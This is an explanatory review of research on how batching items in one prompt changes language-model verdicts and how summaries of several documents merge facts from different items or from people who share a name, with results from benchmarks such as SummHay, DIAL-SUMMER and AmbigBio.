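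One pupil's answer in Xie and Alanwar's data reads "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance". A human graded it correct, as did a small Qwen model when it saw the answer alone. In two random batches the same model graded it partially correct, and in a third it graded it correct again, each time with a probability of at least 85%. For one of the batches, Xie and Alanwar renamed the item labels and reworded the instruction, and the model's grade stayed the same.

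They call grading *separable* if the verdict on an item is the same in every context. If *Y*ᵢ(*c*) is the verdict on item *i* in context *c*, then separability means that

*Y*ᵢ(*c*) = *Y*ᵢ(*c*′)

for every item and every pair of contexts. A context has three parts: the *membership*, which is the set of other items in the prompt, the *order* in which these neighbours appear, and the *slot*, which is the item's own position. Nothing in an ordinary language model guarantees separability. When the model writes its verdict on the twelfth item of 25, it has read the other 24 items and has already written 11 verdicts.

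The experiment covered three tasks with 2,000 items each: rating the harm in social media comments, grading short answers to science questions, and predicting a customer's star rating from the text of a review. Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged every item alone and then in batches of 25. Xie and Alanwar shuffled the items into batches three times, so each item appeared with three random sets of neighbours. They turned each verdict into a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a comment contains insults or worse, and counted the *flips*, the items whose decision differed between two shuffles. If an item gets a "yes" in a share *p* of all random batches, its decision differs between two such batches with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 18% for *p* = 0.9.

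On comments and answers, a new shuffle flipped 11–22% of decisions, depending on the model and the task. Trivial changes also flip some decisions. Renaming the labels or rewording the instruction flipped up to 4.2–8.4%, which leaves 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points that such changes can't explain. In four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, a new shuffle flipped 6–15% of decisions, 4.2 to 9.1 points more than the trivial changes did. The star ratings were much easier for the models, and only 2.9–3.9% of those decisions flipped.

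The effect occurred even though the prompts for answers and reviews included an instruction to grade or rate each one on its own. Smaller batches didn't help much. With five items in the prompt, 9–16% of the models' decisions on comments and answers differed from those they made about the same items alone, compared with 12–23% for fifty items. Five alerts stacked on a phone are therefore not obviously few enough to avoid the effect.

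#### Order, slot and membership

To find out which part of the context mattered, Xie and Alanwar kept an item in its slot and either reordered or replaced its neighbours. In another condition, they reordered the whole batch. A complete reshuffle changes the item's slot, its neighbours and their order, while reordering the batch changes only the slot and the order, so the difference between these two conditions measures the effect of batch membership. Xie and Alanwar express the effects as shares of the variation in an underlying score, which leads to a "yes" if it is above a threshold.

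The order of the neighbours accounted for 42–69% of the variation between shuffles and the slot for 9–32%. Membership accounted for 11–22% by the more precise estimate, and the small remainder came from slot and membership acting together. At least for these tasks, the arrangement of the items therefore mattered more than which items were included. If summaries behave the same way, the same five alerts might produce an error in one order and none in another.

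Small effects on the score can flip many decisions, because an item close to the threshold needs only a small change to cross it. In the statistical model that Xie and Alanwar use, the share of decisions that flip grows roughly with the square root of the variance that the context adds. With the threshold at the median, a context that contributes 1% of the variance flips 4.5% of decisions, and one that contributes 10% flips 14.4%.

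The square root also partly explains why voting helps so little. The five smaller models judged each batch in nine different orders, and the majority verdict was taken for each item. Majorities over three orders left 71–76% of the flips between two shuffles, those over five left 60–69%, and those over nine left 52–60% while requiring nine times as many runs. Reordering a batch can average out the effects of order and slot, but each item keeps the same 24 neighbours, so the effect of membership remains.

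Voting over different batches also varies an item's neighbours. The majority verdict from fifteen random batches still differed from the verdict on the item alone for 8.4–17.8% of items, so batching also shifts verdicts systematically. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, the majority verdict matched the human label on more than half of the items where the two verdicts differed, so the verdict on the item alone isn't always better. Xie and Alanwar still recommend a separate prompt for each ambiguous item.

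#### Two routes between items

Their last experiment bears most directly on how one item gets into the output about another. They stopped a model just before it wrote its verdict on a chosen item, edited the text so far, and checked whether the decision changed. Replacing the neighbours' texts with those of another batch, while keeping the earlier verdicts, changed 9–26% of decisions. Replacing only the earlier verdicts changed 7–23%. Reordering the neighbours flipped only 4.0% of decisions on items in the first slot, where the model has not yet written any verdict, compared with about 10–12% in the other slots they examined.

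What the model has already written about one item therefore affects what it writes about the next, in addition to any direct effect of the earlier item's text. Both effects can also occur in a grouped summary.

### Safe on average

These results seem to contradict research that finds batching harmless. According to *Reasoning Under Constraint* (Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues, 2025), Cheng, Kasai and Yu introduced batch prompting in 2023 to save money, since the model reads the instructions only once for several queries. Later studies mostly checked whether batching lowered accuracy.

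Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, had eight commercial models classify 3,962 tweets in batches of 1 to 1,000. For six of the eight, accuracy with 100 tweets per prompt was within two percentage points of accuracy with one, and batching cut token costs by more than 80%. The other two, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, lost 27 to 36 points at the largest batch sizes. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, found a similar pattern when a model has to process many items and combine the results into one answer. Performance declined slightly at about 20 to 100 items and collapsed at larger numbers, and the number of items mattered more than the length of the text.

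Batching can even improve accuracy. Srivastava and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, two models that reason at length before they answer, and found that average accuracy rose from 75.0% with one question per prompt to 78.2% with fifteen. More than a third of DeepSeek-R1's gain came from a single test on scientific tables, where its accuracy rose from 71% to 97% while o1's hardly changed. One explanation Srivastava and colleagues offer is that the models pick up a pattern from the first questions and apply it to the later ones. All the questions in a batch came from the same data set, so there was a pattern to find. This is also an influence of one item on another, but it helps when the items are alike, and unrelated items such as a betting ban and a hospital ward have no useful pattern to share.

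Accuracy can stay the same while many individual decisions change, because new mistakes can replace old ones. If *e*(A) and *e*(B) are the shares of wrong decisions in two runs, and *e*(AB) is the share of items that both runs get wrong, then for yes-or-no decisions

share of flips = *e*(A) + *e*(B) − 2*e*(AB).

Batching can change many of a model's decisions without changing its accuracy. Suppose a model misjudges 20 of 100 comments when it sees them one at a time, and 20 when it sees them in batches. Its accuracy is 80% both times, but if only 13 of the mistakes are the same, each run has 7 mistakes of its own and 14 decisions have flipped. Xie and Alanwar saw this in their data. They measured how reliably the five smaller models rated a harmful comment above a harmless one, or a correct answer above an incorrect one, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Batching changed this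 score by between −0.033 and +0.010, while as many as a fifth of the decisions flipped.

Pipal and colleagues may be right that batching is safe for their purpose, because a social scientist estimating the share of tweets that support a policy can tolerate errors that cancel out. Their paper reports accuracy from a single shuffle but not the number of tweets whose labels changed. The raw outputs are public, so someone could still count the changes.

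Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, counted how many individual decisions changed when studies were batched. They had two models do the screening step of a systematic review, which is to decide from titles and abstracts which studies to include. Each model screened 6,642 studies from five reviews, once with one study per prompt and once with 20. Batching changed 5.6–26.7% of Llama-3.3-70B's decisions and 1.3–14.0% of GPT-5-mini's, depending on the review.

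In one review, batching raised Llama's overall score from 0.37 to 0.46, even though it made 85 decisions worse and improved only 29. In batches, the model accepted 101 studies that it had rejected one at a time, and 29 of them belonged in the review. The score rose because the measure gives extra weight to finding relevant studies, so those 29 outweighed the 72 wrongly accepted.

Batching made Llama accept more studies in the four reviews where few were relevant, but in the one review where about half were relevant, the share it accepted fell by 25 percentage points. Hida and colleagues suggest that the model may drift towards accepting a middling share of each batch, though their design can't prove it.

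GPT-5-mini's results need more caution because some of the changes under batching may be ordinary instability. When Hida and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt about the expected share of relevant studies, 0.5–6.3% of GPT-5-mini's decisions on single studies and 0.9–9.3% of its batched decisions changed. Llama was steadier, with none of its 6,642 batched decisions changing.

### From a changed verdict to a merged fact

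A flipped decision in the batching experiments is not a conflation error, because the models chose from a short list of labels, and a label can't carry a name or a number from one item to another. Suppose a model has to rate how serious each Osten alert is. It might rate Varga Foods' baby food recall higher because it has just read about a fire that injured 12 people, or lower because a recall seems mild compared with a fire. Either way, the grading would not be separable, but no fact would have moved from one alert to the other.

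In a grouped summary, the wording about each alert should depend on the other alerts, but the facts about it should not. To fit five alerts into one line, the model has to rank them and shorten some, so separability isn't a sensible goal.

The flip rate could overestimate or underestimate how often summaries conflate items. Most flips came from hard judgements, such as whether a rude comment amounts to harassment. Copying "Marta Klein resigned" from a clear alert is probably more like predicting the stars of an enthusiastic review, where few decisions flipped, which suggests that facts move between items less often than verdicts change. But each verdict in a batch of 25 is a single digit with its own labelled place in the output, while a grouped summary is continuous text, often only a few words long. The need to keep it short may lead a model to join two subjects under one verb.

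It is also unclear how much the results depend on the items being unrelated. The tweets in Pipal and colleagues' data were all about content moderation, and the abstracts in each of Hida and colleagues' batches were candidates for the same review. Xie and Alanwar mention their earlier work on a commercial moderation model, in which grouping Chinese comments by topic instead of by file order changed 6.7% and 8.7% of decisions on two test sets. This suggests that the choice of neighbouring items can affect decisions, but it doesn't show whether unrelated neighbours cause fewer errors than related ones.

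No published study from 2026 appears to test frontier models on digests of unrelated items and count the composite claims. The nearest attempt with a large commercial model is *When Auditors Fabricate*, in which Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted errors in scientific papers, such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain", and asked Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. The model found 60% of the errors in two small batches and 2.8% in a larger run of 48 papers, where it also invented phrases, such as "telepathic squirrel", that were in none of the papers.

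It is also unclear whether batch size was to blame. The larger run used six batches of eight papers, while the small batches had seven and three, and the model had found 71% of the errors in the batch of seven. Gemini also had to fetch every paper from a web address, and Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that it may have failed to retrieve them.

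## Benchmarks for summarising several documents

Most measurements of errors in summaries of several texts come from multi-document summarisation, where the texts share a topic. In one study, up to 75% of the models' output counted as hallucinated. Whether such a figure applies to a set of unrelated alerts depends on how the researchers built their benchmark and what they counted as an error.

### Documents written from a list of facts

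Grading a summary of 100 real articles is slow, because someone has to read all of them to know what belongs in it. For *Summary of a Haystack*, Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) instead had a language model make up a list of facts, which they call *insights*, and then write documents containing them. They therefore knew in advance which facts a good summary should include and which documents contained each fact.

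SummHay, a benchmark by Laban and colleagues, starts from a topic, such as three students preparing for an exam. A language model divides the topic into about ten subtopics, such as managing stress, and writes roughly five to ten insights for each. Each insight has to be specific, so it should mention a number, a date or a name. For each document, a program picks insights at random from several subtopics, and the model writes about 750 words that include all of them. A set has 100 documents, and each insight appears in at least five. The benchmark has ten sets, five of conversations and five of news articles, with 92 questions in total.

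The system under test receives a question, such as what the students discuss about managing stress. It answers in bullet points and cites the documents behind each one. Its *coverage* score is an average over the expected insights, with 100 for an insight it reports fully, 50 for one it reports partly and 0 for one it misses. Its *citation* score combines the precision and recall of its citations in a standard measure called F1:

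F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Laban and colleagues give an example in which a summary should include three insights about stress: a student takes a 5-minute break after every 25 minutes of study, a student uses the meditation app Calm for 15 minutes each morning, and a student does 10 minutes of deep breathing each night. One summary reports the breaks fully, Calm partly and the breathing not at all, so its coverage is (100 + 50 + 0) ÷ 3 = 50. For the breaks, it cites one correct document and one incorrect one, and misses four others it should have cited. Its citations for that insight therefore have a precision of 50% and a recall of 20%, for an F1 of 29.

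Suppose a summary instead claimed that a student uses Calm for 10 minutes each night. This composite claim takes the app from one insight and the time from another. It would probably earn 50 points for partly covering the Calm insight and lose nothing for the false detail. Coverage measures what a summary leaves out, so a system can score well on it while mixing up facts.

The citation score is more informative here because it depends on whether the system attributes each fact to the right source. Laban and colleagues tested their systems both with all 100 documents in the prompt and with only the most relevant ones, up to about 15,000 tokens.

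| | Coverage, all documents | Coverage, relevant documents | Citation, all documents | Citation, relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.1 | 76.6 | 16.2 | 54.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 76.2 | 81.4 | 22.3 | 50.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70.0 | 67.6 | 51.0 | 64.1 |
| Human writers | not tested | 74.5 | not tested | 73.9 |

With all the documents in the prompt, Claude 3 Opus reported nearly as many of the insights, but its citation score was less than half as high. A low citation score can mean that the model cited the wrong documents, which may be a sign of conflation, or that it cited too few. A bullet that correctly cites just one of the five documents containing an insight scores only 33. Even a wrong citation doesn't make the bullet false, because the same insight appears in several documents.

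Later work on the same documents has often not measured false statements. Pratapa and Mitamura (2025), in *Scaling Multi-Document Event Summarization*, scored systems on SummHay and two datasets of real news by how much of the expected content their summaries included, and left evaluating faithfulness to future work.

### What the 75% counted

In *From Single to Multi*, the source of the 75% figure, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) used the SummHay documents to study hallucination. They drew 500 random sets of each size (2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 documents on the same topic) and asked five models to summarise what each set contained about one subtopic. The models, all long since superseded, were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2 72B.

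The models had to answer in bullet points but could decide how many to write. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, then compared the bullets with the insights that the documents were known to contain on that subtopic. For one summary,

hallucination rate = (bullets that match no expected insight) ÷ (all bullets),

and Belem and colleagues averaged this over all summaries. Depending on the model and the number of documents, the rate was between about 20% and 45% for news and between about 52% and 75% for conversations.

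This definition of "hallucination" covers much more than false statements. Suppose a model is asked about stress and writes four bullets. The first correctly reports the use of Calm, the second says that exams are stressful, the third accurately describes a revision timetable, and the fourth gives the wrong time of day for someone's use of Calm. If the judge rejects the last three, the hallucination rate is 75%, although only the fourth bullet is a conflation error. The second is useless, and the third is true but belongs to another subtopic.

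Belem and colleagues checked over 700 bullets by hand, from summaries that each covered two documents, and found that most errors were of these harmless kinds. The table below shows their results for news summaries on one subtopic. The rows add up to more than 100% because a bullet could have several faults.

| Model | Generic or uninformative | Ignores the instructions | Misrepresents a detail | Fabricated | Errors examined |
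|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 39% | 19% | 0% | 31 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 53% | 22% | 0% | 55 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79% | 23% | 11% | 9% | 47 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60% | 72% | 16% | 4% | 25 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 53% | 87% | 36% | 3% | 60 |

Bullets that ignored the instructions were mostly off-topic or repetitive. Conflation errors could only be among the misrepresented details or the fabrications, which together make up about a fifth of GPT-4o's errors. The share of conflation errors must be lower than that, because the misrepresented details also include exaggerations and one person's opinion reported as everyone's.

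The number of documents had little effect on the rate either. Between sets of 2 and sets of 10, the rate changed by no more than about 5 percentage points for most models and by up to 10 points for Gemini. If models often joined facts from different documents by mistake, the rate would probably rise more steeply, because the number of pairs of documents a model could mix up grows from 1 to 45.

Conflation could exceed 75%, though, because Belem and colleagues counted a bullet as correct even if it matched an expected insight only in part, so some composite claims could have passed. Counting partial matches as errors would have made little difference for news but would have changed the results for conversations by around 30%.

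The judge also wrongly marked some bullets as hallucinated, and Belem and colleagues found that most of these merged two high-level ideas. The documents supported these bullets, but the judge matched each one to a single insight, so a bullet that combined two could fail. So the models were joining facts from different insights, and many of the joins were legitimate. An automatic score of this kind can reject a correct combination, such as "Mayor quits and coach gets betting ban", as well as a conflation, such as "Mayor quits over betting".

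#### Topics that the documents never mention

Belem and colleagues also asked the models about subtopics that fitted the general theme but appeared in none of the documents. The prompt told the models to answer "No insights found" in such cases. Llama 3.1 did best, declining to write a summary in 71% of the news cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote one anyway in up to 79% of cases, and GPT-4o in up to 44%. The models made this error more often when given more documents.

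An ordinary digest of alerts has no required topic, so this problem needn't arise. But some apps produce digests with fixed headings, such as "Sport" or "Action items". When no item fits a heading, a model may put one there that belongs elsewhere, or make something up, instead of leaving the heading empty. The test counted only whether the models wrote a summary, so it doesn't show which of these they would do.

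#### Small gains from tidying up

Finally, Belem and colleagues tried to remove bad bullets after the model had written them. They kept only the first five bullets of each summary, or had a model delete bullets that were off-topic, repetitive or only restated the subtopic. No method changed the overall F1 score by more than 3 percentage points. Keeping the first five bullets worked best, raising GPT-4o's score on news by 2.5 points, while deleting bullets that a model considered off-topic lowered the same score by 2.6.

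At best, these methods reduced hallucinated content by about 7 percentage points, but they could also remove up to 6% of the relevant information. Belem and colleagues suspect that the models used to delete bullets were poor at recognising bad ones. They also note that a bullet often mixed good and bad material, so deleting it removed both. None of the methods checked whether a bullet combined facts from different documents, so the results don't show much about how hard it would be to remove composite claims.

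### Labels closer to conflation

More recent benchmarks have error labels that come closer to what went wrong with the two Kleins. For *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B summarise conversations between a person and an AI assistant, and trained annotators marked the errors in 192 summaries. Their label *wrong linking* means that the summary connects the wrong pieces of information from the conversation. In their example, the assistant suggests "roasted beets and potato salad", and the summary turns this into roasted potato and beet salad. *Speaker misattribution* means that the summary credits one speaker with something the other said.

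About 70% of the summaries had at least one hallucination. Most types of hallucination each occurred in roughly 15–30% of summaries, and 24% of summaries had an error in the order of the turns or in who was speaking. The rates would be lower if counted per sentence. The summaries had 835 sentences in total, and an error of this kind typically affected only one sentence, so an error found in 20% of summaries would affect about 5% of sentences.

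This is good evidence that a capable open model can link information wrongly even in a short, coherent text, but weaker evidence about separate items. The beets and the potatoes came from the same line of the conversation, and a model that mixes up neighbouring words in a menu may still keep two alerts apart. Speaker misattribution is closer to the kind of error that could occur in a digest of work messages, but these conversations had only two speakers, with very different roles.

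Ramnath and colleagues also asked other models to find the errors. GPT-5 scored 69% at spotting summaries with wrong linking and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 54%, where guessing would score 50%. On speaker misattribution, they scored 71% and 73% respectively. A benchmark that relies on a model to count wrongly linked facts may therefore miss many of them.

The annotators' rules also affect which conflation errors a benchmark catches. *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark for summaries of novels, allows a summary to combine several actions of one character in a sentence, but counts swapping the actions of different characters as a hallucination. This is close to the distinction between a legitimate join and a conflation error. But the rules also accept any cause the summary gives for an event, so an annotator following them might accept "Varga recalls baby food after fire".

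#### Finding the counterpart

A model has to work out whether two statements are about the same thing before it can safely combine them. Hossain and Karmaker (2026), in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, tested this step with pairs of texts about the same event or topic, including news reports and peer reviews. They asked 14 open models to list separately the pairs of statements that agree, the pairs that conflict, and the statements that occur in only one text. The strongest model, Gemma-4-31B, had F1 scores of 61% for agreeing pairs and 49% for conflicting pairs, but about 76% for statements found in only one text.

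To see why the pairs were harder, Hossain and Karmaker broke the task into steps. When they asked Gemma whether two statements agreed, it scored 90%. When they gave it the relevant statements from both texts and asked it to match them up, it scored 68%, and when it had to find the statements itself, it scored 61%. A smaller model, Qwen-3-8B, fell further, from 87% to 62% to 41%. Part of the drop comes from the test format, because a model can get many yes-or-no questions right by guessing. Even so, recognising that two statements match seems much easier than finding the match for a statement among many.

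Hossain and Karmaker also sorted 300 of Gemma's errors by hand. In 13% of them, the model had linked statements to the wrong counterparts. Half of the errors came from the task of finding statements that appear in only one text, which involves no pairing. Wrong links therefore made up about a quarter of the errors in the other two tasks. These are shares of the errors Hossain and Karmaker selected, so they don't measure how often the model makes such errors. A version of Qwen-3-8B trained on the task gained 15 to 28 points, depending on the list.

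In a batch of unrelated items, each statement appears in only one text. Statements of this kind were the easiest for nearly all of the larger models to list. This suggests that unrelated items are easier to keep apart than related ones, at least when a model is asked to list statements rather than write a headline.

#### Counting facts under the wrong document

*The Rarity Blind Spot* (Maekawa, Iso and Bhutani, 2025) reports perhaps the most useful number, although its benchmark doesn't test summarisation. The researchers gave models 10 to 40 artificial résumés or news summaries and asked them to copy each document's rare features word for word into a separate list. Because the researchers had placed every feature themselves, they could see when a model listed one under the wrong document.

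Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best of the ten models tested. In the hardest condition, with 40 documents, only 22% of the features it listed were correct. Nearly all of the rest were features that the document did have but that weren't rare. Just 1.9% of the listed features came from another document and were absent from the one they were listed under.

That rate is low considering how easy the documents were to confuse. The model had to handle 40 at once, all of the same kind and with the same sections. But some features were so common that the count could miss a mix-up. If 25 of the 40 résumés mention project management and the model copies it from the wrong one, the right one will often mention it too. A mix-up between unrelated alerts would not be hidden this way, because moving a betting ban from one Klein to the other makes the summary false. The task also differed from a grouped summary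 in that it gave each document its own list and asked for exact copies.

Another benchmark uses easily confused facts in a summarising task. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, had a model write 200 financial texts full of nearly identical names and similar figures to provoke mix-ups in the summaries. They used the texts to compare ways of detecting hallucinations, not to measure how often mix-ups occur.

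One of their results suggests that asking a model several times may not catch such errors. They generated ten answers to each prompt and grouped those with similar meanings. For 99% of the hallucinated cases in this set, all ten answers fell into one group, so the grouping showed no disagreement. The models may have repeated the same mistake each time, or the grouping may have been too coarse, since two paragraphs that differ only in a company's name are very similar overall.

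### Where in a summary errors fall

Several of these studies also recorded where in the summaries the errors were. In the summaries that Belem and colleagues examined, later bullets were generally less accurate than earlier ones. The first three were an exception, because models tended to open with a vague general remark. GPT-4o and Gemini often finished with one or two bullets that emphasised the main point or lesson.

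Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, found a similar decline in summaries of single long documents. They split each summary into five equal parts and measured how well the source supported the atomic facts in each part. For Llama 3.1 8B, with a source of about 8,000 tokens, the scores from first to last were 0.76, 0.70, 0.72, 0.69 and 0.61. Human summaries of news articles didn't show this pattern, so the decline isn't just due to important facts coming first.

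Scores may drop in the last part of a summary because the model relies more on its own earlier sentences as the summary grows. Llama's attention to the text it had already written was much higher by the last sentence. Mistral 7B showed no such increase, and its scores mostly stayed level. This is only a correlation, but it fits with Xie and Alanwar's finding that a model's earlier verdicts affect its later ones. When Yang and colleagues had Llama summarise a source in pieces and then merge the results, the drop in the last part shrank from 10.3 points to 2.0.

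However, the late errors are probably not mostly conflation errors. In DIAL-SUMMER, material that wasn't in the conversation tended to appear at the end of the summary, often as a closing comment, while wrong linking and speaker misattribution were most common in the middle. Yang and colleagues' score would also miss many composite claims, because it checks each atomic fact against whichever part of the source supports it best.

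A document's position in the prompt also affects how faithfully it is summarised. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, matched each summary sentence to the document that supported it best. On several datasets, sentences about documents in the middle were less faithful than those about the first or last ones. Because this method compares each sentence with one document at a time, it comes close to testing single-item support, but it also gives lower scores to sentences that correctly combine two documents.

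These patterns are hard to apply to summaries of phone alerts. A summary of five alerts may be a single line, with no late section in which accuracy could decline, and the alerts together are shorter than most of the documents in these tests. The patterns are more relevant to a weekly digest of 50 abstracts, where the middle abstracts and the last lines of the summary would be sensible places to start checking.

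### Current models

Most of these error rates come from models released in 2024 or 2025. The more recent *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5 on five datasets. One of them, DiverseSumm, consists of sets of news articles about the same event. In blind comparisons, human readers preferred human-written summaries to the models' summaries in 66–90% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset.

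On a five-point scale, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, while those by GPT-5.4 and Claude read more smoothly. Even strong models from 2026 were still modestly behind careful human writers on faithfulness. The readers gave one overall score for faithfulness, so we don't know how much of the gap was due to conflation. Liu and colleagues also checked atomic claims against outside sources, but such a check can miss two people merged into one if each separate fact is true.

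### From related documents to unrelated ones

Conflation errors in a summary depend on two things: how often the model joins facts from different items, and how often such a join is wrong. If a summary contains *j* joins on average and a share *f* of them is false, then

conflation errors per summary = *j* × *f*.

Related documents raise *j*, the number of joins, because the task is to combine sources and the documents are full of similar names and figures. They also lower *f*, the share of joins that are false, because two facts about the same fire can usually be combined without error. A model is less likely to join unrelated items, but any join it does make is likely to be false. With invented numbers, a summary of related articles that has ten joins, 5% of them false, contains 0.5 errors on average, while a digest of unrelated items that has one join, with a 60% chance of being false,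 contains 0.6. None of these benchmarks reports *j* and *f* separately, so their results don't show which kind of summary has more errors.

Published hallucination rates for related documents very likely overestimate conflation in a digest. Much of what Belem and colleagues counted as hallucination was off-topic content, which can't occur in a digest that covers everything. The results on statements found in only one text, and the 1.9% rate of features listed under the wrong document, also suggest that models usually keep facts separate when each has its own place in the output.

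Length is the main reason for caution. SummHay summaries run to 200 or 300 words, and each fact appears in at least five documents, so a model has several chances to read a fact and plenty of room to report it. An alert appears only once and may get three words in the summary. None of these benchmarks tests whether such tight limits produce more false joins.

Unrelated items can also resemble related ones by accident. If two items mention different people named Klein in the same town, a model may merge the facts about them as it would for two articles about one person, but merging them is always wrong here.

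## Tests with different people who share a name

Items that mention different people with the same name are the clearest test of conflation, because a researcher can trace each fact in the output to one of those people. This test also avoids the uncertainty in the case of the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, where the error may have come from either the search or the summary.

### The AmbigBio test

The most direct study is *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, the source of the false Dick Hanley biography. Chiang and Lee drew 500 names at random from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles on different people with the same name. An average of 4.6 people shared each name in this collection, called AmbigBio.

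For each name, a search program fetched five Wikipedia passages of about 100 words. A model then had to write a biography of "the person" using only these passages, and cite them. The five passages covered about 2.2 people with that name on average. Each passage kept its title, such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", and the prompt warned that some results might be irrelevant. The model could therefore choose one person and ignore the rest, or write about each separately.

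Chiang and Lee tested two Llama 2 models, Vicuna, Tulu 2 and a 2023 version of ChatGPT. They classified each paragraph by how many real people its facts came from and how many people an uninformed reader would think it described:

- **One biography, one person.** A paragraph on John Stewart, for example, described only a politician from Northern Ireland.
- **Several biographies, several people.** A paragraph on Joseph F. Smith described a president of the Latter-day Saints and then, clearly separated, a congressman from Pennsylvania.
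- **One biography, several people.** The paragraph reads as the life of one person but uses facts about two or more. This is a conflation error.

The Hanley biography switches from a swimmer to a football coach without marking the change. A reader would combine the swimmer's birth in 1936 with the coach's death in 1970 and conclude that Hanley died at 33 or 34.

### Scoring by person

FActScore, the share of a paragraph's atomic facts that Wikipedia supports, takes no account of whose article supports each fact.

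Chiang and Lee's version, D-FActScore, first puts facts into the same group if a reader would think they were about the same individual. For each group *A*ᵢ, it then finds the real person whose article supports the most facts, and checks the group against that article alone, *C*ᵢ*:

D-FActScore = (1 ÷ |*A*|) × Σᵢ Σ **1**[*C*ᵢ* supports *a*],

where |*A*| is the number of facts in the paragraph, the inner sum runs over every fact *a* in group *A*ᵢ, and **1**[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. In words, it is the share of facts that are true of the one person who best fits the description. The same grouping could help to check summaries.

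Wikipedia supports both of Hanley's dates, so the two dates alone have a FActScore of 100%. But they belong to one group, and each man's article supports only one of them, so their D-FActScore is 50%.

A longer example begins with John Hemming, a British explorer and historian from Vancouver. It then adds a second John Hemming's schooling at Clapham Grammar School and a third's physics degree from Magdalen College, Oxford. Each fact has support in some article, so the FActScore is 100%. The D-FActScore is 71%, which is consistent with the explorer's own article supporting ten facts out of fourteen.

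This is still a lenient score. If Wikipedia supports every fact, a paragraph that mixes *k* people can't score below 1/*k*, because the best match is the person with the most facts. The paragraphs had about 21 facts each, so a single misplaced fact, such as a false death date, would lower the score by just under five points, however badly it misled the reader. The gap between the two scores therefore shows how many facts are misplaced, not how many paragraphs merge people.

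Citation recall, the share of sentences supported by the passages they cite, has the same weakness as FActScore. If one sentence gives Hanley's birth year and cites the passage about the swimmer, and the next reports his death and cites the passage about the coach, both count as fully supported. In the experiment, the models' citation recall was only 55–73%, so false biographies with near-perfect citations didn't arise in practice. This weakness would matter for an app that links every line of a digest to its source, because a correct link doesn't show that two neighbouring lines are about the same person.

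### How often the models merged people

Three freelance fact-checkers scored 100 paragraphs from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Gap | Apparent biographies per paragraph | Real people per paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 6.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu 2, 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 | 16.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The gap was roughly 8 to 16 points for the two open models, which often merged people. Llama almost always wrote what looked like a single biography, but used facts about 1.7 people on average. Chiang and Lee don't report how many paragraphs merged people, but if none mixed more than three, these figures imply that at least about a third of Llama's paragraphs did. The size of the gap is less certain, because a second fact-checker scored only ten paragraphs per model and agreed with the first on 74% of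 Llama's facts.

ChatGPT did better mainly because it usually wrote a separate biography for each person, but it lost six points, so it still attributed some facts to the wrong namesake.

Llama had a higher FActScore than Tulu but a lower D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee found that Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, whereas Tulu copied less faithfully but was better at telling people apart. A model can therefore copy carefully and still conflate people if the copied sentences don't make clear whom they describe.

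An automatic version of the score, run on all 500 names, gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama 86.4 and the 13-billion one 86.0. The larger model included more people but still didn't separate them properly. The automatic score is higher than the human one, at 86.4 for the same Llama paragraphs that the fact-checkers had scored at 78.4.

Fame also didn't explain much about which person a model chose. When the passages covered several people but the model wrote about only one, it chose the one with the most Wikipedia page views in just 45–55% of cases.

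### Judges, senators and lakes

*AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) uses short questions instead of biographies and includes places, organisations and works as well as people. Each of its 36,098 questions contains a name that fits several Wikipedia articles. For a question about the state where Judge Day was born, the passages describe three judges, from Alabama, Rhode Island and Ohio. A *complete* answer gives each judge's full name and state. A *merged* answer gives several states without saying whose they are, as in "Judge Day was born in Alabama, Rhode Island, and Ohio."

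Some mergers were absurd. Asked when Senator Grundy served, a small Llama model answered that he was in the Senate from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838. It had combined passages about Joseph R. Grundy and Felix Grundy, even though the titles gave their full names.

Lee and colleagues tested the models with and without two worked examples of complete answers:

| Model | Complete, no examples | Complete, two examples | Merged, no examples | Merged, two examples |
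|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 26.9% | 20.3% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 32.8% | 43.5% | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| Llama 2, 13B | 12.9% | 21.5% | 23.0% | 22.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.0% | 10.1% | 20.2% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4 | 38.9% | 58.6% | 21.0% | 12.8% |

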